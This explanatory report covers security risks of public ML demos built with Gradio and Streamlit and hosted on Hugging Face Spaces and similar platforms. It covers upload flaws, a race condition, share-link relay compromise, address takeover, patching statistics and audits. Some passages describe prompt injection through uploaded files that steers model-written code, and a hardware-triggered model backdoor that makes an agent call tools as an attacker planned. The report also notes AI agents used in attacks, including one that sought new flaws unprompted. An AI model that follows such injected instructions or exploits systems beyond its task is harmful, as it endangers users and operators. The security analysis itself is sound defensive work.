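In the second dispute, input does cross a boundary, but the attacker gains little. Streamlit developers can restrict the upload box to certain file types, such as PDFs. In February 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that only the browser enforced this restriction, so an attacker who altered the request could upload any type. *New Streamlit Vulnerability Enables Cloud Account Takeover Attack* (Aviv, Moravchick and Waizel, 2025) describes how the researchers then took control of a cloud machine.

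The attack by Aviv and colleagues needed a second flaw, which they put in their test app themselves. The app saved each upload under the name the visitor gave it, without checking for path traversal. They used this to replace the file that lists who may log in to the machine remotely, and then logged in. The machine was also open to the internet, and its cloud permissions let them go further. They say clearly that the path flaw was not part of Streamlit, but their article's title attributes the whole attack to the uploader.

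In March 2025, Streamlit added a server-side check in version 1.43.2 but declined to call the gap a vulnerability. It argued that the setting was meant to filter choices in the interface and that developers are responsible for handling uploads safely. Cato Networks then asked MITRE twice for a CVE number and had received no answer by late July 2025.

Streamlit's argument is reasonable about the takeover, since a file of the wrong type is harmless until the app does something dangerous with it, such as loading it as a model. The argument is weaker about the file-type setting, because a developer who allows only PDFs could easily assume that the server refuses everything else. Gradio's maintainers published an advisory for the equivalent gap in their drop-down menu, but said that it was not severe by itself. That seems the better way to classify the Streamlit case too.

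Some demos deliberately run code written by a model. For example, a visitor might ask a data-analysis chatbot for a chart, and the model writes a Python script that the app runs to draw it. The visitor can also ask for a different script, so the app effectively lets strangers run code. If the script runs in the demo's own process, it can read the developer's secrets, which gives the visitor access the developer didn't intend even though every part of the app worked as designed. Running the script in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no secrets or other users' data, limits the visitor to what the developer meant to offer.

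Hidden instructions in an uploaded spreadsheet can steer the script, just as they can steer a chatbot's reply, so someone other than the visitor may also control it. This is prompt injection that leads to code execution, and it can harm a visitor who is the app's only user. A developer who runs such a tool alone on a laptop is therefore still at risk from files that strangers created, although safe from strangers' requests.

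The model's creator is another possible attacker. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK built a model with a hidden behaviour that depends on tiny rounding differences between processors. On the chosen hardware, the model makes an AI agent call its tools as the attacker planned. A developer could test the model on one machine, see nothing wrong, and deploy it on another where the behaviour appears. In an ordinary demo, the altered output would only be text on a page, but an app that runs what the model writes would carry out the attacker's commands.

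## How an attacker can change what users see

Tampered output is a result that an attacker has altered or replaced but that the demo still shows as the model's own. This can happen even when the model is working correctly.

In an adversarial example, the attacker changes an input, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the model computes a wrong answer, which the page displays unchanged. To distinguish this from interference with the result, a developer can run the visitor's original input through a clean copy of the model. If the copy gives the same wrong answer, the error came from the model. If its answer differs from the one on the page, something interfered with the result.

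This test suits a classifier, which normally gives the same picture the same label every time. It is less reliable for a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, because two genuine answers can differ. The test also has to use the visitor's original input. If an attacker swaps the visitor's photo on its way to the server, the model may label the substitute correctly, but the visitor still gets tampered output.

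An attacker can change what users see by interfering with the page, the connection between the browser and server, the server, or the address visitors use to reach the app.

### In the visitor's page

An attacker who gets a script into a demo's page, for example through an uploaded file, can have the script wait for the model's result and then overwrite it. The change happens only in one visitor's browser, so other visitors see nothing unusual and any record of the result on the server is still correct.

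Gradio's upload flaw, CVE-2024-47872, lets a script in an attacker's uploaded file run with the demo's origin, so the script could load the demo in a frame and change what it displays. In a chatbot that displays HTML, a reply can also show a false result in a box that looks like part of the interface.

### Gradio's race condition

When a browser opens a Gradio app, the server sends it a configuration that describes the page. One entry, the root, is the web address where the page sends uploads and requests. An attacker who changes the root can redirect that traffic, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-47870*.

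Gradio has to determine the root because a server behind a proxy often has no record of its own public address. Proxies therefore add a header containing the address the visitor requested. A copy of older Gradio code on Hugging Face shows that Gradio built the root from this header whenever a request included it. Gradio then wrote the root into the app's configuration and changed the file addresses there to match. Any caller can forge this header unless a proxy in front of the app replaces it.

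The forgery would have affected only the attacker if every visitor had a separate configuration. Because visitors shared one, Gradio had a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of overlapping operations. An attack could go like this:

1. A visitor opens the demo, and Gradio writes the correct root into the shared configuration.
2. Before Gradio sends the configuration, it handles a request from the attacker, whose forged header names the attacker's server. Gradio overwrites the root.
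3. The visitor's browser receives the configuration with the attacker's address in it.
4. The visitor uploads a file, and the browser sends it to the attacker's server.

The attacker can't time a request exactly but can keep sending requests until one arrives in time. The visitor's address bar still shows the demo's real address because the page came from there.

Trail of Bits, whose auditors found the flaw, warned that an attacker could use it to steal uploaded files and chatbot conversations, and the NVD entry lists login details as well. An attacker whose server receives the visitor's request can also return a false result, though neither source mentions this. The attacker can either invent the result or pass the request to the real demo and edit the reply.

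The severity scores hardly reflect this risk. GitHub's score of 7.1 ("high"), which NVD repeats, is based on a serious loss of confidential data and no ability to alter anything. OSV's *GHSA-xh2x-3mrm-fwqm* (2024) lists 7.0 and 8.8, also "high", for a limited loss of data, a limited ability to alter it and a serious disruption of service. Disruption seems the least likely aim of an attacker who can quietly answer in the demo's place. Under CVSS 3.1, rating disclosure and alteration as high and disruption as none gives 7.4, so the total would barely change. Readers can't tell from the total alone whether a flaw lets an attacker change what users see.

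Version 5.0 fixed the race condition. GCVE's *CVE-2024-47870* (2024) reproduces the CVE record, which appeared on 10 October 2024, the day after that release. NVD lists no workaround for older versions, but in the older code on Hugging Face, a full web address set by the developer took priority over the header, which should have protected apps configured that way.

### Share links and the server behind them

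A share link sends all traffic through a relay, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. Before version 5.0, Gradio did not enforce HTTPS between the developer's machine and the relay, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-47871*. Someone who intercepted that connection, perhaps on the developer's Wi-Fi network, could read uploads and change the answers returned to users. Visitors would still see a padlock in their browser, because it covers only the connection between the browser and the relay.

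OSV's *CVE-2024-47871* lists a severity score of 8.2 ("high"). The score does not count any ability to alter data, although the description mentions modified responses. Developers who could not upgrade could work around the vulnerability by avoiding share links.

An eavesdropper on one developer's network can reach only that developer's demos, but Trail of Bits found a way to reach everyone's through the central server that tells each app which relay to use. A misconfiguration in nginx, the web server program on that machine, let outsiders reach services meant only for the machine itself, including the control interface of Docker, the program that runs containers. The interface required no password. Anyone who can give Docker commands can start a container with access to the machine's whole disk, which is how the auditors gained root access, the highest level of control.

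An attacker with the same access could have directed every Gradio app that created a share link to a malicious relay. Trail of Bits warned that such a relay could record all the traffic, and it could also have changed the results users saw. Encrypting the tunnel would not have prevented this, because the tunnel ends at the relay, which can read everything sent through it. Share links lasted at most 72 hours at the time of the audit, so within that time every working link would have gone through the attacker's relay.

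The central server still had code and settings from an older sharing system. Gradio's developers removed them after the audit and encrypted the tunnel in version 5.0. Gradio's current guide describes a connection encrypted with TLS, which HTTPS also uses.

Gradio 5.0.0 also tightened a check on the tunnel program, which Gradio downloads to the developer's machine. A wrong checksum now causes an error instead of only a warning (Gradio, 2024). A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and a mismatch means that the file has changed. An attacker who replaced the tunnel program could have controlled the demo's traffic and run code on the developer's machine. Trail of Bits rated the missing check "low", presumably because the attacker would first have to interfere with the download.

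### On the server

An attacker who can run code on the server can replace the developer's function or load different weights. An attacker with a stolen write token can instead change the model's files on Hugging Face and wait for the demo to download them. Every visitor then gets the altered results, and so does every program that calls the demo through its API.

A stranger could have changed some apps on Hugging Face Spaces without finding any flaw in their code. Hugging Face's Dev Mode lets developers edit a running app through the browser. The platform puts the editor's access token in a web address, and popular web servers log the addresses that browsers request. Gu and colleagues found that any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public Space. Of the 1,807 public Spaces they counted with Dev Mode on, 15 had the token in their logs. The token would have let a stranger open the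 editor and change what the app shows. According to the paper, Hugging Face had not yet fixed the exposed logs when the researchers contacted the apps' owners.

A malicious app can also tamper with other apps on the same platform. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier mistake at Replicate, a model-hosting service, that put several customers' apps on a shared network. A malicious app on that network could have manipulated the other apps' results.

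An attacker could also have targeted Gradio itself. Its automated release process ran third-party programs identified by labels that their owners could move to different code. Hugging Face acknowledged that someone could have exploited this to tamper with a release, which would have put the attacker's code into every app that installed that release. Hugging Face fixed this before version 5.0 as well.

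### Under a deleted Space's address

A Space's identifier consists of its owner's username and the app's name, separated by a slash, as in `clinic/xray-demo`. Hugging Face creates the subdomain by replacing the slash with a hyphen, which gives `clinic-xray-demo.hf.space`. Usernames can contain hyphens, so `clinic-xray/demo` maps to the same subdomain.

While both Spaces exist, Hugging Face avoids a conflict by adding random characters to the newer one's address. But Gu and colleagues found that once the owner had deleted `clinic/xray-demo`, the addresses no longer conflicted and Hugging Face gave the old address to the newer Space. Any website that had embedded the original would then show the attacker's app, even though nobody had changed the website.

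The Space's page on huggingface.co is safe from this trick because its address keeps the slash. To take over that page, an attacker would need the original username, which Hugging Face lets others register after the owner deletes the account.

An attacker could impersonate most Spaces with a hyphen in their identifier in this way after they are deleted. About 47% of the public Spaces the researchers examined had a hyphen, and a suitable username was free for nearly all of these. Deletion is also common. The researchers saw 5,069 Spaces disappear in 30 days in April and May 2025.

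It is less common for another website to keep embedding a deleted Space. Using a search engine for web page source code, Gu and colleagues found 172 Spaces embedded on 152 websites, and nine of those websites were exposed to a takeover. They call this a lower bound because embedded frames are hard to search for. Judging by the names, most of the nine sites offered image or video generation. One embedded a face-search app, to which visitors presumably uploaded photographs of people.

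The researchers managed to contact eight of the nine websites. They report that Hugging Face fixed several of the problems they disclosed and paid them $2,369 in rewards. They don't say whether Hugging Face stopped the reuse of old addresses, so it is unclear whether the takeover still works.

### What attackers have done so far

Almost everything known about tampering with demos comes from researchers. Trail of Bits gained root access to a server that Gradio's sharing service depended on, which is stronger evidence than finding a flaw by reading code, but it did not report redirecting anyone's traffic. Gu and colleagues tested attacks only on their own apps and accounts. Neither their paper nor the published accounts of the two Gradio CVEs identify a real user who received tampered output.

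Most of the malicious apps that Gu and colleagues found in use had purposes other than changing what users see. Their paper lists 27 Spaces with backdoors or other malicious code, and classifies two of them, whose names refer to Kuwaiti visas, as phishing. The attackers seem to have published these apps themselves instead of taking over someone else's, though one backdoor spread to a second account when that account's owner copied the Space.

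Another 43 apps contained software for mining cryptocurrency. One on Replicate advertised image upscaling and hid the mining program from the list of running processes. Attackers who mine this way have a good reason not to change the app's results, since a user who gets the expected picture is less likely to investigate.

These findings are of little use for estimating how often attackers change results, because the researchers' tools searched code for backdoors and mining software and would not have detected a forged header or an altered reply in a share link's tunnel.

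### A chest X-ray demo

Suppose a hospital's research group publishes `clinic/xray-demo` and embeds it on the department's website. The demo takes a chest X-ray and returns "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", with a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model. A doctor uploads an X-ray that shows pneumonia. The model would label it correctly, but an attacker wants the doctor to read "no pneumonia".

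| Where the attacker interferes | What the attacker does | Who sees the false label | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | A script changes the label after it arrives | Visitors whose browsers run the script | The heat map doesn't fit the label, or another browser shows a different label |
| Route | A forged header sends the X-ray to the attacker's server | Visitors who load the page at the wrong moment | The browser's developer tools list requests to an unfamiliar site, or the label changes after a reload |
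| Server | The attacker replaces the function or the weights | Everyone | An X-ray with a known diagnosis gets the wrong label |
| Address | The group deletes the Space, and the attacker's copy takes its address | Everyone who uses the old link or the department's page | The original Space is missing from Hugging Face |

In all four cases, the address bar shows the address the doctor expects, and the padlock looks normal. The doctor can't rely on the page's design either, because an attacker can download a public Space's code and copy its appearance.

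A cruder attack redirects users to another site, but the address bar then shows that site. A Gradio login flaw from 2026 allowed links that began with a real hf.space address but sent people to another site when they logged out, according to Corgea's *Gradio has an Open Redirect in its OAuth Flow*.

Visitors also may not get the warning that an unexpected camera request would give them. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face gave embedded Spaces broad browser permissions by default. If a visitor had allowed one Space to use the camera, a malicious one opened later could use it without a new prompt.

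Uploading the same X-ray again may expose the race condition, because the attacker has to get the timing right a second time. It won't expose a replaced model, which gives the same false label each time. Testing with an X-ray whose diagnosis is known also wouldn't expose an attacker who changes only some of the results.

The doctor might well look at the X-ray and disagree with the label. But medical models make mistakes without any attacker, so the doctor would probably blame the model. To find out what happened, the research group would have to run the same X-ray through a clean copy of its weights, which it would do only if the doctor reported the error.

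## How the risk compares with that of ordinary web services

A demo could be riskier than an ordinary web service, such as an online shop or a company forum, for any one of four reasons. It might have more flaws, have flaws that stay unpatched for longer, give an attacker access to more valuable things, or be less isolated from other systems.

Most of the evidence comes from a survey of public demos by Gu and colleagues. They treat demos as a new kind of target, but also write that demos "face similar input injection risks to traditional web services". They did not run their tools on ordinary web applications, so their figures show how common a problem is among demos, but not whether it is more common there than in ordinary applications.

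### How often demos have flaws

Gu and colleagues collected the code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 public apps between September 2024 and December 2025. Hugging Face hosted 938,602 of them, Replicate 25,340 and the Chinese platform ModelScope 8,604.

The researchers' tool looked for injection flaws by tracing visitors' text through the code. It started from the text boxes in Gradio and Streamlit and, on Replicate, from the text inputs of the functions that run or train a model. General-purpose rules for such data-flow searches start from the parameters of a web request and miss text that reaches the developer's code through a framework. A second search started from the developers' secrets and flagged places where those secrets could reach the logs.

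The researchers then checked random samples by hand:

| What the tool looked for | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor's text run as code or as a command | 1,442 points in code | 300 | 83 (28%) | About 400 |
| Secrets written to logs | 936 apps | 500 | 94 (19%) | About 175 |

The estimates assume that the samples are representative. Even if they are, sampling error gives a range of about 330 to 460 for injection and 155 to 200 for secrets.

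The apps had stored their secrets as the platform recommends, but then printed them. The second count may be too strict, because Gu and colleagues excluded as false alarms some apps that logged a key only when a call to another service failed, and those apps still leak the key the first time such a call fails.

The risk of injection is concentrated in a small group of apps, including those that pass visitors' files to tools such as ffmpeg. Most demos never start a shell or run text as code. The researchers counted only 2,547 apps that call functions that do, and as many as one in six of those may have an injection flaw. Across all the roughly 490,000 apps in which the tool could trace text, there were about 400 injection flaws, so fewer than one app in 1,000 would have one even if every flaw were in a different app.

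The tool also missed some flaws. Gu and colleagues checked 100 risky-looking apps that it had not flagged and found three with injection flaws and two that leaked secrets. That rate suggests there are a few dozen more injection flaws. The search did not cover XSS, SSRF or the unsafe loading of model files, so it doesn't give a total for all flaws in demos.

The first premise is unproven without a matching survey of ordinary web applications. The nearest comparison is a 2023 case, cited by Gu and colleagues, in which 4.7 million exposed logs from Travis CI, a service that builds and tests ordinary software, contained more than 73,000 credentials. The units differ too much to compare rates, but developers of ordinary software clearly also print secrets in logs.

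Demo apps may be riskier than ordinary web services because their developers are often researchers with little experience of web security, and they accept complicated files from strangers. On the other hand, the framework handles most of the web traffic, so a developer who writes thirty lines of Python has fewer chances to make a mistake than one who writes a shop with accounts, payments and a database. But a mistake in the framework affects every app built with it.

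### What the number of CVEs measures

Radical Notion, a site that compiles vulnerability records, counted 47 CVEs for Gradio between 2021 and mid-2026, 23 of them "high" or "critical". Corgea lists 80 advisories for Gradio, but many are duplicates, and they also cover 47 different CVE numbers. GitLab's list for Streamlit is about a tenth as long.

These counts depend heavily on how hard people have looked for flaws. Of the 47 CVE numbers on Corgea's list, 33 are from 2024, the year of the Trail of Bits audit. Twelve of those fall in the same narrow range as the flaws from the audit, so they probably came from it.

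Bug bounties account for many of the others. According to huntr's *gradio-app / gradio*, researchers submitted 73 reports about Gradio, and 19 earned rewards of $125 to $1,500, for a total of $11,250. Most of the other reports were duplicates or were rejected or marked as merely informative. Huntr now offers $0 for Gradio reports at every level of severity, and the newest report on the page is from May 2025.

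Corgea lists three Gradio CVEs from 2025 and four from 2026. One of the 2026 flaws, the simulated login that exposed a real token, had been in the code for about two years, so Gradio had more flaws in 2025 than that year's count shows. A low count for a given year can mean that fewer people were searching.

Search effort probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Gradio and Streamlit, because Snowflake also runs a bounty programme that has given researchers a reason to examine Streamlit. Gradio has more features that can go wrong, because it downloads files from web addresses, forwards requests to other people's Spaces and opens tunnels to laptops. The two projects also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Streamlit declined to apply the term to a gap in its upload box, whereas Gradio published an advisory for a similar gap in its drop-down menu.

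A high CVE count can be a good sign, since each entry usually describes a flaw that the maintainers have fixed. The count is a poor guide to the security of a demo whose developer never installs the fixes.

### How long demos stay out of date

Gradio's maintainers can fix flaws quickly. According to the timeline reproduced by Security Boulevard, Horizon3 reported a file-reading flaw in Gradio on 17 December 2023, and Gradio 4.11 fixed it three days later. Other fixes take longer, and huntr lists the project's time to fix as 76 days.

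The longer delay comes after a fix is released, because a demo stays vulnerable until its developer installs the new version. Gu and colleagues checked each app's Gradio version against the OSV database and found that 139,475 apps, or 14.34% of those surveyed, were affected by at least one of five flaws that they class as remote code execution.

The share is much higher among apps that use Gradio. Hugging Face and ModelScope host about 462,000 Gradio and Streamlit apps combined, so at least 30% of the Gradio apps were running one of these old versions.

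The figure is good evidence of late patching, but poor evidence that attackers can run code on these apps. The researchers' list of contributions refers to "139,475 apps with known RCE flaws". Later in the paper, they explain that they counted versions and that an app on the list may not be exploitable. This caveat doesn't go far enough, because none of the five flaws lets a visitor directly run code on a hosted demo:

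| Flaw | What is vulnerable | What an attacker could do to a hosted demo |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6572 | A job in Gradio's own build process | Nothing directly |
| CVE-2024-1540 | Another job in the build process | Nothing directly |
| CVE-2024-1728 | The upload button | Read files, including secrets |
| CVE-2024-39236 | A function that developers run on their own code | Nothing, unless the app passes visitors' input to it |
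| CVE-2024-47867 | The download of the program that creates share links | Nothing, if the demo doesn't use a share link |

The first two flaws are in workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically when someone changes a project's code or proposes a change. According to Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting gradio package* (2024), an attacker who controlled the name of a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) could inject shell commands into a workflow called "Generate changeset". NVD's *CVE-2024-1540* describes a flaw in a workflow for deployment and visual tests that could let an attacker steal secrets or alter Gradio's code.

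GitHub Security Lab reported flaws in Gradio's workflows, including one that exposed tokens for deploying Spaces. Such flaws are serious for the project, but the workflows run on GitHub, not in the demo, so an old version of Gradio doesn't make a demo more vulnerable to them. If an attacker used such a flaw to alter a release, a developer who upgrades promptly would be more likely to install it than one who never upgrades.

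The two flaws probably ended up in the count because vulnerability databases attach flaws to packages. Snyk tells users to upgrade to version 4.1.2, although their copies of Gradio never run the workflow. GitHub withdrew its advisory for CVE-2024-1540 less than four hours after publishing it, as CIRCL's *GHSA-xcgp-r7r8-2hc9* (2024) records, but OSV's *CVE-2024-1540* (2024) still lists the flaw with a score of 8.6.

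GitHub also withdrew its advisory for CVE-2024-39236. That vulnerability can't have added many apps to the total, since GCVE's *GHSA-9v2f-6vcg-3hgv* lists Gradio 4.36.1 as the only affected version.

CVE-2024-47867 probably added the most, because it affects every version before 5.0. But the flaw concerns a tunnel program that a Space doesn't need, because a Space already has a public address.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2024-1728, lets a visitor read files. Gu and colleagues don't say how many apps had it, but 113,286 of the apps they counted matched more than one of the five flaws. Based on the affected versions, most of these apps probably run a Gradio version older than 4.19.2 and so have the file-reading flaw. About 14% of the Hugging Face apps in the survey used secrets. If the older apps use secrets at the same rate, around 16,000 of them have both the flaw and a secret that a visitor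 could steal.

The figure of 16,000 is only a rough estimate of the apps an attacker could gain from attacking. Some of these apps may not be running, some of their secrets may have expired, and Hugging Face's firewall may block the attack. The estimate is still more useful than 139,475, because it refers to something an attacker could do.

Copying makes patching harder because a duplicated Space doesn't receive later fixes to the original. Gu and colleagues found 23,533 apps on Hugging Face whose metadata marks them as duplicates. On Replicate, training a model with someone else's app copies the app's code without telling the user, and another 1,327 apps inherited code this way.

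The researchers also report 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain, Hugging Face's own app for training models. This is more than the total of 23,533 duplicates, which is possible only if the metadata misses many copies, so the true total is probably higher. Every copy inherits AutoTrain's logging settings, which can expose the token that lets a stranger edit an app in Dev Mode.

Fixes can be slow even when someone reports a problem. Gu and colleagues told the platforms about 27 apps with backdoors, and only eight had disappeared by the time they wrote the paper. They also sent 643 emails about flaws and leaks, but don't say how many developers fixed their apps in response.

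The best objection to the second premise is that a hosting platform can protect all its old demos at once, as Hugging Face tried to do with its firewall. The owner of an old online shop on a rented server has no such help by default. No equivalent survey shows how far behind ordinary sites are on updates. Demos probably go unpatched for longer than services with staff to maintain them, but they may do no worse than small websites that nobody looks after.

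### From OpenAI's forum to its code

An attack on OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much can lie behind an ordinary web service. Three researchers from the security company Hacktron started with the company's public help forum and reached its internal code repositories. The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, and has no connection with Gradio or Streamlit. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe the chain:

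1. The forum accepted image uploads, including HEIC files, a format that many phones use for photographs.
2. Discourse's usual image checker could not read HEIC files, so Discourse passed them to an image program called ImageMagick, which relied on a library called libheif.
3. The installed copy of libheif lacked some security fixes. A specially made image could corrupt its memory, which allowed the researchers to run code on the forum's server and gain administrator access.
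4. Users could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A misconfiguration in that login system let the researchers take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees.
5. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change in the internal repository as proof of access.

The work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse had a fix two days later. OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward, which it said was for the flaw in its own systems. Its bounty programme had explicitly excluded tests on the forum.

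This case also weakens the argument that late patching is a problem specific to demos. libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code the year before, but the fix had not reached the Debian Linux package that Discourse used. The researchers found the missing fix by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the package. The photo app could have the same flaw if it used an old copy of libheif to accept photos from phones.

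This case shows that an attacker can gain more from a service's connections than from anything stored on it. The forum held mostly public posts, but its users had access to far more. One case can't show how often this happens, and the researchers chose a company with unusually valuable systems.

### What lies behind a typical demo

By that standard, most public demos offer an attacker little. About 86% of the Hugging Face apps in the survey had no secrets set up through the platform. If such an app also uses public weights and has no login, an attacker who takes it over can use some computing time, collect whatever visitors upload, and mislead them through the page. An online shop that stores customers' names, addresses and orders is usually a better target.

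Gu and colleagues counted 253,755 secrets in 132,853 apps, or almost two per app on average. The most common secrets in logs were keys to language-model services, cloud tokens and database passwords. The researchers also found 3,418 different secrets that developers had written directly into the code or container images of 4,846 apps across the three platforms. One was a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's own team, which was in the container image of an official Replicate app and in 76 other apps.

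A demo can also hold private data. The survey found 65 apps with a password written into their code, which anyone who reads the code can use. One of them, a Wichita State University app built to help students choose a major, had an administration page that recorded what students submitted. Gu and colleagues reported the problem to the app's developer.

Their tool also flagged 9,372 apps that log what visitors type. The researchers used a language model to sort these inputs by variable name and label, which classed 62 apps as logging medical information and 138 as logging credentials. These numbers are less reliable than those for secrets, because a label shows what the developer expected visitors to enter rather than what they entered. The researchers also don't report checking a sample of these apps by hand.

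Few developers delete their demos, although they treat them as disposable and people who think the risk is exaggerated often describe them that way. During 30 days in 2025, 5,069 Spaces disappeared, about 0.5% of the total. At that rate, about 94% of Spaces would still exist a year later. A developer who forgets a demo after a conference may leave it online with a working token.

The third premise therefore holds only for some demos. A background remover with public weights is less attractive to an attacker than almost any service with customer accounts. But a demo that holds a company's cloud credentials can be as valuable as the forum was, and its developer may not realize it needs protection.

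### How well hosting isolates demos

Gu and colleagues tested how well the three platforms isolate apps. On each platform, they privately deployed a chatbot that ran whatever they typed as a shell command, and used it to look for network connections to other apps, exposed credentials for the system that manages the containers, and unsafe access to shared storage. They found none of these problems on any platform.

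Isolation between visitors to the same app was much weaker, because their requests could share a container, temporary files and logs. Ordinary web services also handle many users' requests in one process, but those with accounts normally record who owns each order or message and check this before displaying it. A typical demo has no accounts and keeps everyone's uploads in the same folder.

This difference matters less after a code injection, because an attacker who can run code on a shop's server can usually read the database directly, with the shop's own permissions. However, many ordinary services keep their database, login system and payments on separate machines, so the attacker may have to break into several. In a small demo, the model, the secrets and the uploads are often all in one process.

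Mistakes by the platform can also undo the isolation its containers provide. Hugging Face issues 24-hour access tokens for private Spaces, and Gu and colleagues found that a token still worked after its owner had deleted the Space and the account. An attacker could register an account name that a company was likely to want, obtain a token for a private Space there, and delete the Space and the account. If the company then took the account name and created a Space with the same name as the deleted one before the token expired, the token would open it. The attacker could repeat this daily until the company did so.

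To find out whether attackers could guess the names, the researchers compared names on Hugging Face with those on GitHub. About half of the 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging Face shared a name with an organisation on GitHub. Of the 10,548 apps belonging to these organisations, 515 had exactly the same name as one of their GitHub repositories. An attacker using GitHub names would therefore guess the organisation's name fairly often, but the app's name only about one time in twenty.

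A breach of the platform itself could bypass the separation between apps, and customers of any cloud service run a similar risk. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got into its production infrastructure. Hugging Face said that the agent had not affected any Spaces.

The fourth premise is strongest for a demo that runs on a laptop with a share link. Few companies would put a public web service on an employee's computer, next to personal files and inside the office network, but adding `share=True` to Gradio's `launch()` call does this. A demo in its own container on a hosting platform may be better isolated from other customers than a site on a cheap shared web server.

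### What attackers have exploited

None of Gradio's 47 CVEs was in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack when Radical Notion compiled its figures, although 24 of them had public exploits. The catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, after CISA added 245 that year, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. If demos were much riskier than other web services, they should appear in such records of real attacks.

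CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities regularly includes ordinary web software. In July 2026, CISA added four flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). One was in Adobe ColdFusion, a platform for building web applications, and two were in page builders for the website system Joomla. The fourth was in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications in a browser. Another Langflow flaw followed in August, and SecurityWeek reported that month that cloud credentials had been stolen through MLflow. Attackers are therefore interested in machine-learning tools, but the ones in the catalogue are tools for building and managing AI systems rather than demo frameworks.

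Gradio's absence from CISA's catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks, because very few vulnerabilities are added. GitHub issued 7,761 CVE records in 180 days, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28414* (2026). Even if no other organisation issued any, CISA's 245 additions in a year would be less than 2% of the total. At that rate, Gradio's 47 flaws would on average produce less than one entry, so its absence is what one would expect if attackers targeted it about as often as other software.

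Other records have lower thresholds. The Shadowserver Foundation's list, which is based on what its honeypots observe, had 1,307 entries in August 2026, according to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*. It includes CVE-2024-1561, the Gradio flaw that let callers copy files into the cache. GCVE's *CVE-2024-1561* (2024) shows 25 connections on 6 September 2026, but the averages for the week and month round to zero. This looks like occasional scanning rather than a sustained campaign.

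The same record includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In September 2026, the estimated probability for CVE-2024-1561 was 9%. That is higher than the estimates for about 95% of the flaws EPSS rates, because attackers ignore most flaws.

The security company VulnCheck added CVE-2026-28414, the file-reading flaw on Windows, to its own list on 31 May 2026, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-28414* (2026). CISA's assessment from March recorded only a public demonstration. The two records may not conflict, since attacks could have begun after March. Exploit Intel also lists a ready-made test that lets anyone with a common scanning tool search for apps with this flaw.

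Such tools make even an unimportant demo more likely to be attacked. A person who chooses targets by hand will probably ignore a background remover, but a program that scans the whole internet will try it. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used an AI agent to find and exploit systems connected to the internet. When one approach failed, the agent looked for another flaw without being told to. The attacker also manually broke into systems running Marimo, a Python notebook that, like Streamlit, can turn a script into a web app.

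## Which defences work, and who has to apply them

Hugging Face hired Trail of Bits to look for flaws in Gradio before the release of version 5. According to Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2024), the work took four engineer-weeks. The auditors examined apps on a developer's machine and on Spaces, share links, and the automated jobs that test and release Gradio. They worked from a list of possible attacks, such as reading files from the server, sending requests to its internal network or bypassing its login.

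Trail of Bits lists 27 findings from July 2024: 8 "high", 1 "medium", 11 "low", 6 "informational" and 1 undetermined. Six of the high-rated flaws were in Gradio's server and two in the service behind share links. Hugging Face reported fixing everything, and Trail of Bits checked the fixes before version 5.0 came out on 9 October 2024.

The Gradio team also added tools to catch new mistakes. Semgrep and CodeQL, which search code for risky patterns without running it, now check changes to Gradio automatically. Fuzz tests run important functions on large numbers of generated inputs. According to Trail of Bits, these tests found flaws during the audit.

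### What the audit missed

Hugging Face wrote at the time of the audit that nobody can prove software has no vulnerabilities, and researchers have since found more in Gradio. Some were in code that the auditors could have examined, and at least one arose from a later change outside Gradio.

| Flaw published in 2026 | Was it there during the audit? |
|---|---|
| Simulated login that gave away the owner's token | Yes |
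| Malicious Space that misdirects the proxy | Probably |
| Login links that redirect to another site | Unclear |
| Windows paths that pass Gradio's check | No, a later version of Python caused it |

The clearest example of a flaw the audit missed is the one Tenable reported in the simulated login, which affected every version from 4.16.0 until the fix. Security Boulevard's timeline dates version 4.11 to December 2023, and 4.19.2 followed in February 2024, so the faulty code was at least four months old when the audit took place. One of the audit's findings concerns routes that Gradio left open in apps with OAuth, so the auditors had looked at sign-in. Automated tools would probably have missed the flaw too, because the code ran as written and the mistake is visible only to someone who checks whose token the server hands out.

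Red Hat lists every version before 6.6.0 as vulnerable to the malicious-Space attack. An open-ended range sometimes means that nobody checked how far back a flaw goes, but Gradio's proxy already had a list of permitted addresses in early 2024, so at least part of the code is older than the audit. GitLab gives the same open-ended range for the login redirect, but there is less other evidence of how old that flaw is.

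Gradio's developers could have caught the Windows flaw by running their security tests on Windows with each new version of Python. The auditors could hardly have found it, because Python 3.13 came out three months after their review.

Trail of Bits was too optimistic about file paths when it wrote that the Gradio team had taken "systematic measures to prevent entire classes of bugs from recurring". Its audit found that Gradio had its own versions of several security-critical path functions, but rated this finding only "informational". Three months after the release, GitLab's *Gradio Blocked Path ACL Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) described how changing the case of letters in a path bypassed a developer's list of forbidden files on Windows and macOS. In March, OSV's *Gradio Path Traversal vulnerability* (2025) described another way to bypass the same list.

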